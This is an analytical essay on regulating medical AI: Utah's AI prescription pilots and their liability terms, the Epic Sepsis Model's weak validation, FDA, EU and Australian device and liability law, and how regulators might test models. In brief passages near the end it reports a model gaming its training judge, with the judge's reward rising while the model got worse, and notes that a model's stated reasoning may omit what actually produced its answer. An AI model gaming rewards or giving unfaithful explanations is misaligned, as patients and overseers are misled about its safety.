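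In *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk*, Doctronic replies to critics that requiring a doctor for every renewal accepts the shortage of doctors as permanent. It cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medication as prescribed. Only some of those deaths are relevant, since people also skip drugs because of cost or side effects. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. Still, the argument has some force. A woman who goes three weeks without apixaban because she can't get an appointment may have a stroke, and a count of the AI's mistakes would not include her.

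The board gained some influence through a working group that now discusses proposals with the office before approval. This matters because the slides for the board mention about 40 new proposals.

### The October pilots and first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah added three pilots, described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). August AI's system, like Doctronic's, may only renew existing prescriptions. In the pelvic floor therapy pilot, Expect Fitness may assess patients and give them physical-therapy exercises. Nolla Health's system goes further than the earlier prescribing pilots because it may diagnose acne and propose a patient's first prescription for it.

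Nolla may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. Hard stops require the software to block a request or hand it to a doctor if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne or a known reason to avoid the drug. The pregnancy stop works only if the patient knows she is pregnant and reports it.

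Acne is a reasonable place to start because a wrong cream usually causes irritation or wasted time, whereas a wrong blood thinner can kill. Nolla's oversight is also tighter than Doctronic's in several ways. Two independent Utah-licensed physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, and a severe adverse event returns the whole service to full review.

| Pilot | What the AI may do | Agreement with doctors needed to leave the first stage |
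|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | No figure in the signed agreement |
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Over 98%, then 99% in the next 1,000 cases |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose milder acne and prescribe skin treatments | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

(Legion's figures come from TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.)

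Nolla's threshold is lower than Legion's, even though starting a drug is a bigger decision than continuing one. The lower figure may be fair, because doctors probably disagree more about how to treat acne than about whether to continue an antidepressant. The more serious problem is that the office's FAQ does not specify how to count agreement for Nolla when two doctors review each case. Doctronic's results would fail a 95 per cent test if only the first doctor's verdict counted (91 per cent), but pass if either doctor's approval were enough (97 per cent).

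The condition on hard stops also depends on how often patients trigger them. If 20 pregnant women applied during the first stage and the software stopped all of them, it could still miss up to 14 per cent of pregnant applicants in the long run.

None of these companies has yet shown how its system performs without prior review. Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months into its partnership with the state. Its initial 12 months end on 24 October 2026, and the FAQ says the office must decide whether to continue after that. The October prescribing pilots also begin with doctors approving each prescription. Utah launched them with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*), and the FAQ says independent firms and academic health organisations will examine the companies' decision logs.

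### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Suppose the woman on apixaban renews during the last phase, when no doctor reads her file beforehand, and the ibuprofen leads to a serious bleed. She can sue Doctronic, since the agreement leaves her remedies intact. But in May the office found that the company's terms of service disclaimed malpractice liability and any doctor–patient relationship. The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient renewing three drugs every month would pay $72 in six months, so her cap would have been $200.

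The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. It later listed updated terms among the pilot's improvements in its slides, and according to the current FAQ, companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The legal scholar Michelle Mello had already criticised the contract in March, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), for leaving Doctronic's accountability unclear. She is listed as a member of the state's advisory group on healthcare AI.

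Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, Becker's Hospital Review reported in January. Such a policy could help a patient by paying for a mistake that no individual doctor made. But Doctronic's signed agreement has no insurance clause. The FAQ requires companies either to buy malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves, but sets no minimum amount. A company that insures itself pays claims from its own funds, so a patient could win a large claim against a small company and still not receive the full amount.

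The named doctor's position is the least clear. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and the FAQ describes that person as the accountable practitioner, whose licensing standards are "untouched". But under the Doctronic agreement, the division cannot enforce its unprofessional conduct rules against a doctor who is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. The office's summary of contract changes omits this clause. A doctor who reviews a renewal in the first phase is more than the named prescriber, so the exemption probably matters most later, when the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy. The patient could still try to sue the doctor.

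It is fair not to discipline a doctor for a decision the doctor never saw. Otherwise Doctronic's physicians would become the "liability sinks" that critics of AI oversight describe. But the state then can't present that doctor as accountable for the renewal, because the doctor could tell the patient only what the log contains.

The state carries little of the risk, because Doctronic must cover claims against the office and the division that arise from its work under the agreement. The patient's complaint to the office could at most lead the office to change or end the pilot. That is a real sanction for a company whose business depends on permission to prescribe, comparable to a doctor losing a licence, but the patient still has no one who must explain her renewal to her. The office could require each company to name a senior clinician who must explain renewals to patients, has the authority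 to change the system, and is not exempt from discipline for how it runs.

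## Sepsis prediction software and the limits of medical device law

Utah's AI prescribers work under contracts that the state can end at any time. Years earlier, hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that predicts sepsis, without such a contract and without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The program came with Epic Systems' record software, which 56 per cent of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

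The original version of the model, released in 2018, adds up weighted items from the patient's record and converts the total into a risk score. It recalculates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. The model does not propose treatment.

### The 2021 test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores against the records of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

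At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model would have triggered alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent. Only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases (67 per cent). Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* adds that 60 per cent of the missed patients still received timely antibiotics. Together, the published figures give this breakdown:

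| Patients with sepsis | Timely antibiotics | No timely antibiotics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged them | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| Model missed them | about 1,025 | about 684 | 1,709 |

An alert could have made the most difference to the about 867 patients who did not get timely antibiotics. The model flagged about a fifth of them, and staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find one patient in this group.

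Jercich quotes Epic's reply in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the study's configuration hypothetical. It said that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would use a higher threshold to get fewer false alarms. It also said that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom clinicians might have missed.

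The last point is fair, but changing the threshold would not fix the model's poor performance. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more than 67 per cent of sepsis cases, and the AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and timed onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition. But the original model used antibiotics as an input, so a high score could simply reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes a later study in which the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before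 patients received treatment or tests.

Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUROCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

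In its reply, Epic also shifted some accountability to its customers, since each health system had to choose its own threshold. *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company made the same point when another study found the alerts less timely. Hospitals can fairly be held accountable for the thresholds they choose, but changing the threshold cannot make a weak score accurate.

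### The replacement

Epic began developing a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new version uses the international consensus definition of sepsis. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital system can train it on its own records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* dates the new version's release to November 2022.

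Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| Measure, range across four systems | Original version | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
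| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version is clearly better, but 74 to 87 per cent of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copies another's setting could miss many more patients than it expects.

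The analysis also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the score then. These patients made up 30 per cent of the sepsis cases in Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught 42 per cent of cases there. No predictor could give much warning for such patients, but a hospital should know that the model doesn't cover them.

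The study didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives. The model was also in live use, so its alerts may have prompted some of the antibiotics and cultures that the researchers used to define sepsis.

In August 2025, version 2 was making live predictions at 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Four years after the Michigan study, each customer still decided whether to stop using the weaker version.

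### When American law treats software as a device

In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as a test result or a guideline.
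3. It supports a health professional's decisions with recommendations.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains how it reads these conditions in guidance that does not bind companies or courts, currently *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026). One of its examples is software that analyses a patient's record to detect sepsis and alert staff. The FDA classes this software as a device because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision, which leaves the professional little time to review the basis for the diagnosis.

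Under that reading, sepsis alerts like Epic's belong under device regulation. Such tools can get through FDA review, as the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a diagnostic program from the company Prenosis, did in April 2024. The example in the guidance did not by itself remove any unreviewed product from a hospital.

Whether the FDA oversees prediction software can depend on how soon the predicted event would occur. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts. If the same program predicts trouble within 24 hours, it is a device that the FDA intends to oversee. The distinction makes sense because people rely more heavily on automated advice when they are in a hurry. But it is based on the type of decision and does not account for the professional's workload. A doctor who has two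 minutes to review a non-urgent recommendation may be no better able to check it than one responding to an alarm.

Developers have long complained that the FDA regulates more than Congress intended. For example, the four conditions in the statute don't mention urgency. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics of the 2022 guidance included the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee. According to the National Law Review, the FDA rejected a formal petition against that guidance in January 2025, then loosened some of the same positions a year later. The FDA no longer treats urgency as a reason for software to fail the third condition, but still considers it under the fourth. It will also tolerate software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

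### A language model under the four conditions

The warfarin patient's clinic used a language model that read her record and proposed a higher dose. The model would meet the first condition because the INR result it used was a single laboratory value. It would be a device if it also interpreted her heart tracing.

The second condition is harder to apply. The FDA expects medical information to come from well-understood and accepted sources. The model may cite a respected dosing guideline, but its weights also reflect forum posts and other pre-training text. A developer could argue that the model only learned language from this text and took the dose from the record and the guideline. Nobody can yet confirm that by inspecting the weights, and the guidance doesn't cover language models.

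The third condition depends partly on wording. "Raise the weekly dose by 10 per cent" is a specific treatment output. The FDA's tolerance for single recommendations would not cover it, because repeating the test or first checking for new drugs was also reasonable. If the software offered all three options, it could meet the condition, even if the nurse practitioner always chose the top one.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the developer describe the intended patients, the required inputs, the data behind the software and the results of validation. The software should also show the facts about the individual patient and flag missing or unexpected data. In this case, a flag reading "no prescriptions from other clinics available" could have shown the nurse practitioner what she still had to check.

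The FDA also wants the professional to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. A language model can print a guideline, match it to the patient's INR and explain the match. The nurse practitioner can verify those reasons, but tests of stated reasoning show that the explanation may omit what produced the answer. A well-designed language model could meet this requirement if "basis" means the supporting evidence, but current models probably could not if it means the process that led to the recommendation.

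The first reading is closer to the statute, which concerns whether the professional has enough information to avoid relying on the software. But the statute depends on whether the developer intends professionals to review recommendations, and does not require proof that they do. A well-documented product could therefore meet it even if users approve nearly every recommendation. A better test would measure how often users catch planted errors. The FDA could ask for this as part of the usability testing it already suggests in some cases.

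Software that makes recommendations directly to patients never qualifies for the exclusion, although the FDA chooses not to enforce device rules against some low-risk products. Utah's agreements waive only state rules, so they leave this federal question open.

### Retraining when a guideline changes

A developer with an authorised device normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits an infusion pump better than a model that must be retrained whenever a guideline changes. Since 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The developer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

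Under the FDA's guidance on these plans for AI, a plan describes the planned changes, sets out how the developer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The device must keep its intended use.

For a change like Australia's to its rheumatic fever rule, an American developer could have a plan with steps like these:

1. Two named clinicians confirm the new rule and its date.
2. The developer corrects the function that marks the model's answers and retrains the model.
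3. The retrained model answers 300 new questions on the changed rule and must get at least 98 per cent right.
4. It also answers 1,000 questions on rules that haven't changed, and no more than five answers that were right before may now be wrong.
5. The developer releases the new version, tells hospitals what changed, and keeps the old version for investigations.

The fourth step is to count newly wrong answers, because overall accuracy may not reflect them. If retraining corrects 20 old mistakes and introduces 20 new ones, the model's score stays the same, but 20 kinds of patient now get worse advice.

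A plan can more easily cover a changed number in an existing rule than a guideline revision that adds a new drug or patient group. The FDA expects planned changes to be specific enough to test, and nobody knows in advance what a guideline committee will decide. The developer would need a new application if the revision extended the product to patients outside its authorised use. A plan could cover the withdrawal of a drug recommendation by requiring that the retrained model never propose that drug in a fixed set of test cases.

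These plans apply only to devices that go through FDA review. A developer that keeps its software outside the device definition can retrain the model as often as it likes without an approved plan. Epic's customers can train version 2 on their own records, so 95 organisations may each be running a slightly different model. The developer of a reviewed device would have to explain in its plan how each local version is tested before use.

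### What makers of predictive tools must disclose

Another federal rule, which Conteh and colleagues describe, covers many products that device law leaves out. Since January 2025, under the HTI-1 rule, the office that certifies health-record software has required certified developers to give users 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's purpose and inputs, how the developer tested it for fairness, how well it performs and whether anyone has validated it on outside data.

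If the rule had existed in 2018, hospitals would have seen how Epic defined sepsis and whether antibiotics were an input, which could have helped them ask better questions about the model. But a disclosure rule doesn't require a tool to work well. A developer can state that no outside validation is available and still sell the tool. The information also goes to the software's users, not to patients.

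In December 2025 the office proposed removing this detailed list from its certification requirements as part of a broader effort to cut regulation. A hospital that relies on the information should therefore require the supplier, by contract, to provide it and to give notice of any retraining.

### European device law and the AI Act

The European Union has no equivalent of the American exclusion for software whose advice a professional can review. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software checking prescriptions for drug interactions and excessive doses can be a medical device. The FDA lists drug-interaction warnings among the functions that are not devices if they meet the exclusion's fourth condition.

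Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, on a scale from I to III. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. An independent body must assess products in class IIa or above before sale. A wrong warfarin dose can kill, so on a plain reading a model that proposes warfarin doses could fall into class III.

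The AI Act classifies any AI device that needs this independent assessment as high-risk and adds further duties. The system must record events automatically, and the provider must tell the hospital how accurate the system is, what its limits are and how to interpret its output. The Act's human-oversight duties also require that staff can understand these limits and override the system.

The provider and the hospital must each keep the AI system logs they control for at least six months, unless other law requires longer. Six months is short for medicine, since both could already have lawfully deleted the logs if the warfarin patient spent a year recovering before she asked for an explanation.

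The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions. That right generally covers a separate list of uses, including systems that prioritise emergency patients, and not medical devices as such. A patient could therefore have a right to an explanation of her place in the queue but not of the dose she received afterwards.

Hospitals cannot yet rely on these duties. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the separate list of uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Until then, AI devices must still meet the Medical Device Regulation, which requires clinical evidence and monitoring after sale but was not written with language models in mind.

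Medical devices might never come fully under the AI Act's high-risk rules. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to a part of the Act where those rules don't apply directly. The Commission could then add similar requirements through device law. The proposal would also relax the classification of some software. It needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

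Manufacturers argue that two sets of rules for one product mean duplicate paperwork and slower access for patients. They have a point about risk management, which both laws cover. But the logging and oversight duties are more specific than anything in the Medical Device Regulation, and accountability would suffer if merging the rules removed them.

### Europe's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may affect developers sooner. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

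Suppose the warfarin patient lived in the EU, and her clinic started using the model in 2027. She would not know how the model worked, and the developer could refuse to tell her. If she presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results or records of similar failures. The court could limit access to trade secrets.

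If the developer failed to disclose the evidence, the court would presume that the product was defective. It would presume the same if the claimant showed that the model broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction had caused the injury. In especially complex cases, the court could also presume a defect, a causal link or both if she showed that they were likely. The developer could rebut any of these presumptions.

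The directive gives a product's failure to keep legally required logs as an example of a broken safety rule. But the AI Act's logging duty for medical devices doesn't apply until August 2028. From December 2026 until then, a patient can't use a breach of that duty to establish a presumption of defect.

The developer would probably argue that its model worked correctly and that the clinic's drug list was incomplete. She could reply that incomplete lists are common and that a safe dosing product would at least include a prompt about new antibiotics. The court would have to decide how much safety a person is entitled to expect. Because the dispute would be about the product's design, she would not need to prove which of the model's billions of weights produced the dose.

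The nurse practitioner's approval would not reduce the developer's liability to the patient. Under the directive, a manufacturer remains liable even if someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. The developer also could not use a contract to limit its liability to the patient, as Doctronic tried to do in its original terms. This eases the problem of doctors taking the blame for software faults, although the nurse practitioner or the clinic could still be liable for negligence under national law.

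Developers still have some defences. In most countries, a manufacturer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover. This defence might cover an unexpected failure in a language model, but it should not cover a failure to consider drug interactions. A developer cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after sale if the cause was an update under its control or the lack of a safety update. A model that still applies a withdrawn recommendation could therefore become defective without anyone changing it.

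### Australia and general-purpose models

Whether a product counts as a medical device usually depends on the purpose its manufacturer gives it. The developer of a general chatbot can say that it is not for medical use, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, report that Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration takes a stricter position, that a general-purpose AI system may be a medical device if it is used for a medical purpose. They say the developer must either stop people from seeking health support through the product or show that it is safe for that use.

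This approach covers the use that disclaimers leave out, but it is hard to apply because people mix health questions with everything else. A chatbot that refuses to discuss warfarin could not warn a patient that her antibiotic is dangerous with it. Showing that the product is safe is more useful to patients than having it refuse to answer, but someone then has to decide what counts as evidence of safety for a model that can answer almost any question.

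Australia exempts some decision support for health professionals from registration, but the exempt software remains a device, so its maker must still meet basic safety principles and report serious harm. In the United States, software that meets the four conditions isn't a device, so the FDA's rules on reporting harm don't apply. Australia's exemption is better suited to language models because it spares developers a full review but still requires them to tell the regulator about serious harm.

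### Showing regulators how a model was trained

Williams and colleagues, who work for the global health organisation PATH, propose "alignment plausibility" as a way to argue that a product is safe. It means demonstrating that a system's values, training and oversight are together consistent with safe and beneficial results. They compare it with biological plausibility, the scientific explanation of why a treatment or test should work. They developed the idea mainly for therapy chatbots but want regulators to use it throughout healthcare.

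The developer would have to support three claims, which correspond to professional codes, clinical training and supervision. It would first state the values that govern the product, in enough clinical detail for others to dispute them. For a therapy product, a general promise to be helpful would not be enough, because reassurance that sounds helpful may feed a patient's anxiety. The developer would then show how it trained the model to follow those values and measured the effect. Finally, it would show how it monitors the product in use, including how it checks for harm that builds up over many conversations, such as dependence on the chatbot.

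The paper illustrates this with an assurance case for a fictional product called TheraGPT. An assurance case is a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. This one covers the whole product, not just the underlying model, for a defined use and group of patients. If monitoring reveals a problem, the developer has to revise the stated values or the training.

Assurance cases for AI are usually based on one of three claims: the system is incapable of harm, outside controls prevent harm, or the system can be trusted even though it could cause harm. Williams and colleagues rely on trust because a therapy chatbot can give harmful answers, and filters that check one message at a time can miss harm that develops over weeks.

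That reasoning is less persuasive for prescriptions and doses. A program can block every request for a pregnant patient or every warfarin increase without a new INR, if the information is in the record. Regulators should prefer such controls where possible, and ask for evidence about training where no list of forbidden outputs would be complete.

A plausible rationale can justify a trial and help explain its results, but it is poor evidence that a treatment is safe. In the 1980s, doctors had a plausible reason to give flecainide and a similar drug, encainide, to people who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Such heartbeats were linked to sudden death, and the drugs suppressed them. In a randomised trial, however, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on placebo.

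Williams and colleagues require evidence from before and after release, and they admit that alignment science is far less mature than physiology. They argue that regulators should adopt the standard now because it would push developers to build better measurements. The standard is reasonable as a requirement to submit information, but it would be risky as a basis for approval, especially since the developer would choose most of the measures. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the weaker judge's reward kept rising while the model got worse, so a developer could have submitted an impressive training record for that model.

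### What evidence works when answers vary

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a regulator needs to know whether its errors are random or consistent. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 test cases and make 20 unsafe recommendations. One always fails on the same 20 cases, while the other has a 2 per cent chance of failing on any case. The regulator would have to repeat the test to tell them apart.

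| | Same 20 cases always wrong | Every case wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in one round | 20 | about 20 |
| Cases wrong in both of two rounds | 20 | 0.4 on average |
| Error rate if the model answers three times and the majority decides | 2% | about 0.12% |

Asking three times nearly eliminates random errors if each attempt is independent and the answer is a simple choice between safe and unsafe. It does not reduce consistent errors, and the warfarin error could easily be one of these, because the antibiotic would be missing from the record in every attempt.

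Repeating the questions also has a limit as a way to measure the overall error rate. If a regulator tests $N$ representative cases $k$ times each, and $p_i$ is the chance of an error on case $i$, the variance of the estimated error rate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{N}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\operatorname{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{k}\right]$$

More repetitions reduce only the second term, which comes from random variation between runs. The first term comes from differences between cases, so reducing it requires more cases. Ten thousand answers to 100 questions would show a lot about those questions but could miss an entire type of patient.

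A developer who repeats the same training with a different random starting point gets a different model, as the sepsis researchers found when they rebuilt their treatment policies. If a product is fixed, the regulator can test the exact version that hospitals will use. Under a change control plan, the regulator instead approves a method for producing versions that don't exist yet.

The developer could test that method on past guideline changes and give the regulator the results as evidence. It could start from an older version of its model, apply ten real changes one by one, and repeat each retraining with several random starting points. The regulator would then see how often the model still followed the old rule and how many unrelated answers got worse. A method that worked nine times out of ten might still be acceptable if the developer's tests reliably caught the failures before release.

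A training record is useful mainly for deciding what to test and for tracing a fault afterwards. It should list the guideline editions, the scoring rules, the judge model and how often that judge agreed with clinicians. It can't show what the model will do for one patient. Investigators also need the output the clinic received, because a model whose answers vary may give a correct one when rerun, making the original error look impossible.

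The most informative tests of Epic's model came from researchers who used their own hospital's records and their own definition of sepsis. A regulator could make independent testing a condition of approval. An independent body would keep a set of cases that the developer never sees and run each one several times on the live product, every month and after each update. The regulator would specify in the approval how many unsafe answers would require the developer to withdraw the version, so that the decision would not be left to each hospital.
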